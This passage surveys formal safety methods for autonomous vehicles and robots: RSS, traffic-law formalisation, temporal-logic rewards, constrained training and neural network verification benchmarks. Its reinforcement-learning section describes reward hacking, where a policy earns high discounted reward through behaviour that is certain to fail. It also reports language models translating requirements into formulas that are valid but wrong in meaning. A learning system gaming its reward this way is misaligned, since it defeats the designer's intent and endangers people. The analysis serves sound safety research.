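IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. A guide to applying the assumptions followed in April 2025, and an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026).

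### Relying on other people

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules to a contract in which each vehicle must act responsibly and in return may assume that the others will. The proof also leaves out physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly. Koopman and colleagues list more plausible ones, including a boulder falling in front of the lead car, a car sliding backwards down an icy hill and a spilled cargo of slime eels.

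Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have two replies. First, a car must still try to avoid a crash when somebody else breaks the rules, provided that it doesn't cause another one. Second, some precautions would make driving impractical. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. To be safe against this at 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would always have to stay 45 m behind the car ahead, and motorway drivers often stay much closer. RSS therefore lets the car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that assumption is false, there may be a crash for which neither of the vehicles involved is clearly responsible.

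The second reply is reasonable as a policy, but it limits the proof's value. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends RSS proofs to junctions, acknowledges that the assumption about other drivers may be false. The allocation of blame can also be wrong. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that a vehicle may help other road users by departing from the RSS response.

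A vehicle can also meet the specification and still produce an outcome nobody wanted. In an example from the 2017 paper, a pedestrian stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the car hits them, it is not responsible. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but a careful driver who saw someone at the kerb staring at a phone would slow down. Koopman and colleagues suggest adding some of this caution through their small domains. For instance, a ball rolling into the street would put the car into a very slow mode, because a child may follow.

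### Errors in the car's own perception

RSS takes the gap and the speeds as inputs. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects that if the car's perception system doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, nothing guarantees that the car will avoid hitting it.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the data needed. A car would have three sensing systems based on different technologies, and a majority vote would decide whether a situation was dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p and reports a false one with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp², where c allows for errors that tend to occur together and equals 1 if they are independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below their target of 10⁻⁹. They concluded that about 10⁵ hours of data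 would be enough, instead of 10⁹.

The result depends heavily on c. If snow tends to blind two systems at once and c is 1,000, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) fail in different ways, which is plausible. But to measure c directly, engineers would have to record joint failures, which are too rare to show up reliably in 10⁵ hours. IEEE 2846 does not help with this, because its working group places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope.

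Later formal work has mostly strengthened the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof, in KeYmaera X, of the rule for following another car, with a translation into Python for testing in simulation. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an earlier paper by the same researchers, which added goals to the rules so that a proof can show that a car pulling over will both avoid a collision and stop where it should. But each rule still covers one type of scenario, and Hasuo warns that the number of scenarios is huge.

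### Traffic law as a specification

Traffic law already tells drivers what to do, so engineers might hope to translate it directly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, tried this with German rules for dual carriageways. They wrote each rule as □(premise → conclusion), with any exceptions in the premise. The rule for changing lanes is short:

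□(lane change → safe distance to the car behind)

The ban on passing on the right needs a much longer premise, because the law lifts it in dense traffic, on most roads in built-up areas and next to certain kinds of lane.

The law often lacked the numbers Esterle and colleagues needed. It requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. Courts had settled on a difference of 10 km/h for trucks, so they used the same figure for cars. They found no usable definition of dense traffic, so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 m. Two of the rules conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, and the law does not make the second rule an exception to the first.

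Esterle and colleagues then checked the formulas against recordings of human drivers at one merging site in Germany and another in China:

| Formalised rule | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to the car ahead, share of time | about 8% | about 4% |
| Too close to the car behind when changing lanes, share of lane changes | about 25% | about 25% |
| Failure to merge in turn, share of vehicles | about 1% | over 2% |

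*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) also found that drivers did not strictly keep to safe distances or speed limits.

These percentages depend on the formulas as well as the drivers. Esterle and colleagues counted many more unsafe gaps than an earlier study because they allowed for a one-second reaction time. They also used the recordings to correct their definitions, since a rule that almost everybody breaks has probably been written down wrongly. Two merging sites also can't represent driving in general. Still, the figure for lane changes is a problem for RSS, whose contract requires drivers not to cut in recklessly, and for imitation learning, because a network that copies these drivers will copy their violations.

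### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no available action satisfies every rule. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the centre line is solid. The car can wait behind the van, cross the line, or squeeze past with too little clearance. If the specification joins the rules with "and", all three options violate it, and the formula does not rank them.

Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019 to deal with such cases. In a rulebook, each rule scores a planned path by how badly the path breaks it, with zero for no violation. The designers rank the rules, though they may leave some pairs unranked. If the ranking is complete, the car can compare paths on the most important rule first and use the next rule only to break a tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to motion planning. Signal temporal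 logic is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed, and its operators can include time limits.

The choice of ranking can have odd results. If clearance comes first, the centre line second and delay third, the car waits behind a stopped van until the van moves. If delay comes before the centre line, the car goes round the van, but it will also cross a solid line to save two seconds behind a cyclist. Engineers could fix this by counting only delays of more than a minute, but they would then have to justify that threshold too.

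### Translation by language models

Few people who use robots can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate requirements into it. A translation may be an invalid formula, which software detects immediately, or a valid formula with the wrong meaning, which a planner or verifier will accept and work from.

In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, produced valid formulas 10.0% of the time and correct ones 7.1% of the time when used on its own. With a full set of aids, including enforced syntax and relevant examples, 92.8% of its formulas were valid but only 38.5% were correct. The aids made the model much more accurate, but they also raised the share of all its formulas that were valid with the wrong meaning from about 3% to 54%. Some of these formulas may be defensible readings of ambiguous requirements.

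Other systems have done better. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that 95.8% of the generated queries were valid. Only 34.7% matched the reference exactly, but 77.8% were judged correct in meaning once the evaluation accepted other ways of expressing the same requirement. One accepted alternative checked whether the control software had marked a sequence as complete, while the reference checked physical coordinates. The two are equivalent only if the software tracks the machine's position correctly.

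The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* cites an accuracy of 72.91% for TR2MTL, a system that used GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules. GPT-4 is now an old model and Mistral-7B is a small one, so neither result shows what the best current models can do.

The mistakes can be hard to spot. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a model that moved an "if … then" outside the "always" that should have contained it. In a driving rule, an error of this kind could turn the first of these formulas into the second:

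□(pedestrian near → slow)

□(pedestrian near) → □(slow)

The first formula requires the car to be slow whenever a pedestrian is near. The second requires this only if a pedestrian is near at every moment of the trip. If the trip includes even one stretch with no pedestrian near, the car can pass every pedestrian at full speed and satisfy the second formula.

The reference answers can be wrong as well. One requirement in *ReasonSTL* is to stay within a certain radius of a point, but the reference formula limits each coordinate separately. The formula therefore describes a square, and for a radius of 1 m it allows positions up to 1.41 m from the centre, at the corners.

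Schön and colleagues avoid invalid formulas altogether by having a small model choose from fixed options instead of generating text. On one of their benchmarks, this model made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model they fine-tuned. But they note that a valid formula can still differ from the intended one.

One way to look for such differences is to translate the formula back into English. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a language model does this, and a model acting as judge scores how well the result matches the original in logic, timing and overall meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies a round trip to 150 Texas traffic rules, and notes that language models sometimes add conditions not in the law. These methods can catch a dropped condition or a wrong time limit, but they are less likely to catch an ambiguity in the original,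 because the word "until" can appear in both English versions without anyone having decided whether the robot has to reach house 4.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want engineers to treat language models as assistants and check their output independently (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). Their checks include whether any behaviour can satisfy the specification, whether each part traces back to a requirement, and whether the specification fits the system's observed behaviour. Engineers can do the last check with recordings, as Esterle and colleagues did. For example, checking a recorded trip against the faulty pedestrian formula would show no violation even where the car had sped past a group of children.

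## Training a policy to meet a specification

Engineers can use a formal specification to train a policy as well as to check it. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, but a temporal-logic formula is only true or false of a whole run. Researchers therefore either convert the formula into an automaton that issues rewards, or calculate how far each run is from violating the formula and use that distance as the reward. Both methods make violations rarer, but neither guarantees that the trained policy satisfies the formula.

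### Rewards from an automaton

An automaton is a simple machine with a finite number of states, which changes state according to which facts are true at each step. Suppose that a delivery robot must visit street 5 and then house 4. Its automaton needs three states: "nothing done", "street 5 visited" and "finished". Training then works as follows:

1. Software translates the formula into the automaton.
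2. At each step, the simulator reports which facts are true, such as whether the robot is in street 5, and the automaton updates its state.
3. The policy receives the automaton's state along with its usual input.
4. The robot earns a reward when the automaton makes an accepting transition, which here is the move to "finished".
5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

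The third step gives the policy a memory. At a junction between the two addresses, the correct turn depends on whether the robot has already been to street 5, and its camera image does not show this.

Some tasks never finish, such as when a robot must keep returning to each of two offices. Manganaris and colleagues represent this task with an automaton whose three states form a cycle. A run satisfies the formula if it goes round the cycle infinitely often, so the robot earns a reward each time it completes the cycle.

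Such a reward is easy to get wrong. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) dates the first rewards of this kind for learning without a model of the environment to 2014. In 2019, other researchers found cases where the policy with the highest reward was not the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and they switched to a different type of automaton.

### Rewards from a satisfaction margin

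For formulas about measured quantities, software can calculate a satisfaction margin, which is a number saying by how much a run meets or breaks the formula. Take the requirement "always keep at least 5 m away", or □(d ≥ 5). The margin is the smallest value of d − 5 during the run:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5)

If the distances are 9, 7, 5.5, 6 and 8 m, they exceed the 5 m minimum by 4, 2, 0.5, 1 and 3 m, and the margin is the smallest of these, 0.5 m. If the third distance is 4.8 m instead, the margin is −0.2 m and the run violates the formula. The average difference is still 1.96 m, so a reward based on the average would hide the violation.

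For "eventually", the margin is the largest value instead of the smallest. When two formulas are joined with "and", the combined margin is the smaller of their margins; with "or", it is the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. These rules give a margin for any formula built from these parts. However, joining a condition on distance and a condition on speed with "and" compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects the result.

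A margin gives more information than a true-or-false verdict because it distinguishes a near miss from a bad collision. During training, it can serve as a reward at the end of each run. If smooth approximations replace the minimum and maximum in its formula, an algorithm can also calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the margin.

### High rewards and broken formulas

The margin of a single run depends on its worst moment, but training usually maximises the average margin over many runs. Suppose one policy has a margin of 0.5 m in every run, and another has a margin of 3 m in 99% of runs and −2 m in the other 1%. The second has the higher average, 2.95 m, so training favours it even though it breaks the formula in one run out of a hundred.

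Discounting causes a different problem for automaton rewards. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives k steps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the total finite but also makes early rewards worth more than late ones.

For example, a robot might have to keep returning to an office forever, earning a reward of 1 for each visit. It can take a long corridor, which is completely safe but takes ten minutes per visit, or a staircase, which takes one minute but has a 1% risk each time of a fall that ends the patrol. A robot that always uses the stairs will certainly fall eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability zero. Yet with γ = 0.99 per minute, its expected total reward is about 49, compared with about 9.5 for a robot that always uses the corridor. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour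 that the designer did not want.

A γ above about 0.9989 would make the corridor the better choice. But if the risk of a fall were 0.1% instead of 1%, γ would have to be above about 0.9999. The designer can't choose a safe value without knowing the risk, and a reinforcement learning algorithm is supposed to work without that information.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. For the simple specification "eventually reach the goal", they constructed a four-state environment where, for every discounted reward, some choice of transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another) makes the highest-reward policy different from the one most likely to reach the goal. This is true even if the reward function has a memory. Rewards averaged over an infinite run avoid the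 problem for "always" and "eventually" on their own, but no single automaton with averaged rewards works for □◇ ("always eventually") in every environment.

Training also stops before it reaches the best possible policy, and even a tiny shortfall can matter a great deal when a specification requires something to hold "always". Suppose the best policy never fails, and the trained one has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each decision. With a reward of 1 for every safe step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the trained policy's expected discounted reward is only about 0.01% lower. But at ten decisions a second, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 28 hours without a failure, and over an unlimited time it will certainly fail. As Alur and colleagues explain, a slight change in the transition probabilities changes discounted rewards only slightly, but it can drop the probability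 of satisfying an "always" formula from one to zero.

Finally, as with the braking rule, training adjusts the network only on inputs that occur during training, but the specification covers every possible input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) make this point about robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. A network cannot learn robustness from data alone because the requirement also applies to inputs outside the data.

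### The limits of learning from samples

For many formulas, no fixed amount of training is enough to give a guarantee in every environment.

The usual standard for such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After sampling the results of its actions N times, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because these are not given to the algorithm.

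*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an algorithm can meet this standard for a formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Stay safe for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

Their argument rests on a very small example. A robot has two buttons and must eventually reach a goal. One button takes it to the goal with probability p per try, and otherwise nothing happens. The other never takes it to the goal, but leads to a dead end with probability p per try. The robot doesn't know which button is which, and until one of them has an effect it has no way to tell. The chance that N tries reveal the difference is at most

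1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, 1,000 tries reveal the difference only about 0.1% of the time, and the rest of the time the robot has to guess.

A lower bound on N follows. If the tries reveal nothing, the algorithm must fail at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons, for any ε below one half. Its overall failure probability in that arrangement is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

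N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million tries if p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Whatever N the designer chooses, it will be too small for some values of p.

A deadline changes the result because it makes a wrong guess matter less. Without a deadline, the right button is certain to work eventually, however small p is, and the wrong button never works. If the robot has only 1,000 steps, the right button works only 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success.

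Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" formulas. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, existing algorithms also needed far more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore a bound. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, list several kinds that earlier researchers used:

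- **The smallest transition probability.** If the designer knows that no possible event is rarer than one in a million, a finite number of tries is enough.
- **The expected time to the goal.** *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) shows, for two-player games, that if this time is at most L steps, a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. With L = 99 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 20,000 steps.
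- **The time the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.** *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a bound that depends on a quantity of this type, called the recurrence time.

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still reach the best policy in the limit. The method of Palasamudram and colleagues starts with a guess at the smallest transition probability and trains on that basis, then repeatedly halves the guess, tightens the tolerances and trains again. With probability one, it eventually produces only optimal policies. But when this happens depends on unknown properties of the environment, so the user can't tell whether training has reached that stage. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) proves convergence for a simpler algorithm that uses no discounting and less memory, assuming the robot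 can't stay forever in a region without finishing. Neither result gives the number of samples needed.

These theorems concern the worst possible environment and do not show that any particular policy is unsafe. They also matter less for vehicles, because a journey ends and engineers can write "no collision in the next ten hours" instead of "no collision ever". That makes a bound possible, but ε must then be smaller than the acceptable risk. If the acceptable risk of a collision is one in a million journeys, a few thousand training journeys will probably include none of the events that matter. Engineers who build a simulator may know its smallest transition probability, but using that number for a real road assumes that nothing rarer happens there.

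### Drones trained on formulas

Recent experiments show how often trained policies still violate the formulas they were trained to satisfy. Several use vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a task, usually described in words, and output a robot's movements.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, gave such a model a temporal-logic formula as an extra input. The model flew a simulated drone through warehouses, visiting several regions in order, while the formula put limits on its position at certain times. They first trained it to imitate flights that satisfied a formula. They then trained it on pairs of similar flights, one satisfying the formula and one breaking it, so that it became more likely to fly like the first. For comparison, they trained other versions to maximise the satisfaction margin directly. These are the results for formulas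 that the models had met in training:

| Training method | Runs satisfying the formula | Average margin | Worst margin | Runs completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3% | −0.35 | −9.11 | 90.5% |
| Imitation of satisfying flights | 61.7% | 0.49 | −5.09 | 87.2% |
| Imitation and margin | 76.2% | 1.62 | −5.72 | 68.5% |
| Imitation and margin, double weight | 78.8% | 2.33 | −5.79 | 45.0% |
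| Logic-VLA (imitation and pairs) | 82.0% | 0.81 | −1.62 | 89.0% |

Logic-VLA was the best of the five but still violated the formula in 18% of runs. The violation rate was about 25% for familiar types of formula with new numbers and 18% for new types.

The two versions trained on the margin show that a high average margin is a poor sign of safety. Doubling the margin's weight raised the average by more than 40% but the share of satisfying runs by only 2.6 percentage points, and the worst run got slightly worse. The drone also completed far fewer of its tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that maximising the margin changes the policy's behaviour more than the formula requires. Logic-VLA's average margin was about a third of the double-weight version's, yet it satisfied the formula more often.

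The model received new images only once every 40 actions, or four seconds of flight, so more frequent updates might prevent some of the violations. The experiment was also entirely in simulation.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) replaces natural-language instructions with formulas. A formula specifies the task more precisely, but it does not guarantee anything about the policy's output. Manganaris and colleagues note that policies that take a numerical encoding of a formula as input can handle many different tasks but lose the formal soundness of the specification.

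### Constraints on average cost

Another approach is to keep the ordinary task reward and add a limit on a separate safety cost. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes how SafeVLA does this for robot models. In simplified form, with r for the reward and c for the cost at each step, training looks for a policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over runs and d is the limit on the average cost. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a penalty weight, which it raises when the average cost is above d and lowers when the average cost is below d.

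The constraint applies to the average, so it has the same weakness as an average margin. If a crash counts as 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy can crash in one run out of a hundred and stay within budget, even without discounting. A budget of zero would rule out crashes in theory, but training only approximates the solution.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tried to improve on this by training a second network, a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. The policy trains only on the task reward when the critic estimates that it can, and only on getting back to safety otherwise. They compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks, with 200 runs of each. A "safe success" is a run in which the robot reaches its goal without any violation, and the cost is the average per run.

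| Task | SafeVLA, safe successes | SafeVLA, cost | ShieldVLA, safe successes | ShieldVLA, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

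ShieldVLA did better on every task, but its cost was never zero, so every task had some runs with violations. The share of runs with a violation cannot be worked out from the table, because the unsuccessful runs include those in which the robot safely failed to reach its goal.

The critic depends on another learned component, a vision-language model that scores each training image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. When Tayal and Nambi replaced these scores with a signal that recorded only whether there was a collision, the wheeled robot became safer but less useful. Its cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, and its safe successes fell from 54% to 31%.

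Changes in appearance also affected the results. New lighting raised SafeVLA's cost on the wheeled robot's task from 14.6 to 22.7. Changing both lighting and colours raised ShieldVLA's cost on that task from 6.9 to 10.7, but reduced its cost on household navigation.

*SafeDojo* (2026) runs constrained training inside a video world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. The robot can then make mistakes during training without damaging anything. But the penalties are also based on predictions, so if the world model fails to predict a collision, the policy isn't penalized for it.

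### Training for a proof

Some training methods aim to produce a policy that a verifier can prove correct. One of them, interval bound propagation, works with whole ranges of inputs. In the braking example, the rule requires the car to brake at 6 m/s² or harder for distances from 32 to 32.5 m and speeds from 19 to 19.5 m/s. The method passes both ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on the output. If the upper limit on acceleration is −6 m/s² or lower, the network satisfies the rule for every input in those ranges, including inputs that did not occur in training.

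The calculated limits are usually wider than the network's true range of outputs. A network might always brake at 6.1 to 6.4 m/s² while the method can show only that it brakes at 5.8 to 6.7 m/s², so the network can obey a rule without the calculation proving that it does. Training can therefore add a penalty based on the calculated limits, which pushes the network towards weights that are easier to verify. Cordeiro and colleagues note that methods of this kind give stronger guarantees than simply turning a formula into a penalty, but usually support only a narrow range of properties.

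Other methods train a certificate along with the policy. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and must meet conditions that together imply the system is safe. In the braking proof, the certificate was the car's spare room, d − v²/(2b), and the car was safe as long as that number never went below zero. For a more complicated system, a second network can learn such a function. A verifier then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the state goes into the training data and both networks train again. The guarantee comes from the final search, in which a sound verifier proves that no such state exists, since a training loss of zero would show only that the conditions held at the states in the data.

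Manganaris and colleagues describe a related method that first approximates a learned policy with a short program, which is easier to verify than a network. When the verifier finds a case where the program is wrong, the method revises the program and tries again. Methods that learn programs as policies have so far worked only in fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, two-dimensional cars and simulated walking robots.

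Training and verification may use different properties even when they are supposed to use the same one. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found such mismatches even for robustness. One common definition requires the network's output to change by no more than a fixed amount when the input changes slightly, while another requires only that its decision stay the same. For example, a small change to an image might lower a network's score for "brake" from 0.9 to 0.55 and raise its score for "coast" from 0.1 to 0.45. The network still decides to brake, so it meets the second definition for this image, but it may fail the first. If engineers train for one definition and verify the other, the proof may fail, or it may succeed for a property they did not intend.

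Vehicle, a specification language, reduces this risk by generating both the training loss and the verifier's queries from the same specification. The loss encourages the property but doesn't guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network. Even repeating the same training run can produce a different network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a case in which identical runs on different computing platforms differed in accuracy by 2.9%.

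## Proving properties of the trained network

The network's weights stop changing after training, so a verifier can analyse the network as a fixed mathematical function. For the braking car, the aim is to prove that the controller brakes at 6 m/s² or harder whenever the distance is below the threshold. This would restore the premise that disappeared with the hand-written rule. The property covers only the network, so engineers still have to combine it with a model of the vehicle.

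### The verification problem

A property of a network f consists of a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

for every input x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

In the braking example, P might be "d is between 32 and 32.5 m, and v is between 19 and 19.5 m/s", and Q might be "the output is −6 m/s² or lower". A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, such as a distance and speed in those ranges at which the network lets the car coast. A single counterexample refutes the property, so to prove it the verifier has to show that none exists among the infinitely many inputs that satisfy P.

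The full braking rule covers every distance below the threshold, which depends on the square of the speed, so the region has a curved edge. Engineers can cover the region with many small boxes like the one above and check each box separately. Boxes that cross the edge require the network to brake slightly earlier than the rule does.

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "true" only when the property is true, and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A program that tried a million random inputs and returned "true" if it found no counterexample would be complete but not sound, because it could miss one.

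### Bounding and splitting

Many networks are built from neurons that apply the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A very small network of this kind is

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1

This is the absolute value of x, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, which some training methods also use, passes the range of x through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) are each between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives an output range of 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the calculation treats the two neurons as independent.

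Branch and bound deals with this by dividing the inputs into cases. If x is between −1 and 0, then relu(x) is zero and relu(−x) is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then relu(−x) is zero and relu(x) is between 0 and 1, so the output has the same limits. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1, and the property is true. If the limits for one case had still been too wide, the verifier would have split that case again. No amount of splitting could prove that the output never exceeds 0.9, because the output is 1 when x = 1, and a search would find this counterexample.

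The method works because each neuron either outputs zero or passes on its input unchanged. Each case specifies which of the two every neuron does, so within a case the network is a linear function and easy to bound exactly. But a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

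Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation limits each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, giving the exact upper limit without any splitting. In larger networks the errors build up from layer to layer, so verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. They can split the input ranges when there are few inputs, but a camera image contains thousands of numbers, so for image networks they usually split on the neurons.

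### Aircraft collision avoidance

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. The benchmark consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

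The properties engineers wrote for these networks make sense to a pilot. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one, which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In the form above, P limits the five inputs to certain ranges, and Q requires that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that could prove such properties of the real ACAS Xu networks. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle relu neurons, and split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

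The benchmark now has 186 combinations of a network and a property. In the 2025 competition, three tools determined whether the network has the property in every combination, within a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools did so again in 2026, and the winner needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs. The network has the property in 139 of the combinations and lacks it in the other 47.

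### What the tools can verify

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on cloud computers of equal cost and give it a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and nine additional benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of it over two months, directed by a team at Stony Brook University. The organisers had changed the set of benchmarks, so the slightly lower percentage does not mean that the tools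 got worse.

The overall percentage is also a poor guide to any particular network. Almost a third of the 2026 instances concern two tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Its results on some other benchmarks were much less even:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
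| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Every property was proved for the largest network in the table, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their instances remained unsettled. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than relu, even though this benchmark uses shallower and narrower networks than usual. The benchmark also excludes images that were easy to verify or refute, so the table understates how often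 verification succeeds on an ordinary image.

The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for vehicles. The three networks recognise German signs with accuracies between 82% and 96%, but no tool proved, in any of the benchmark's 45 instances, that they still give the right answer when every pixel may change by a small amount. The sample is small, with only nine images and five sizes of change for each. The networks also use weights restricted to +1 and −1 for speed, and other designs might do better.

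Training a network for verification makes its properties easier to prove but can lower its accuracy. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained in this way. One, trained on small photographs to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of each colour value's range, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.0% of the images to be both correctly classified and robust. For the corresponding network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, about 5% of the checks across the six networks ran out of time.

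The competition results also show roughly how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, does no splitting. It searches for counterexamples, then calculates simple linear bounds, then optimised ones. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties and settled 1,551 instances overall, about half as many as the winner. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

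Sampling cannot replace a proof because it can miss counterexamples. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 text-classifier properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and local searches, reported 795 of the same properties as true, so at least 362 of its answers were wrong. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Errors in the verifiers

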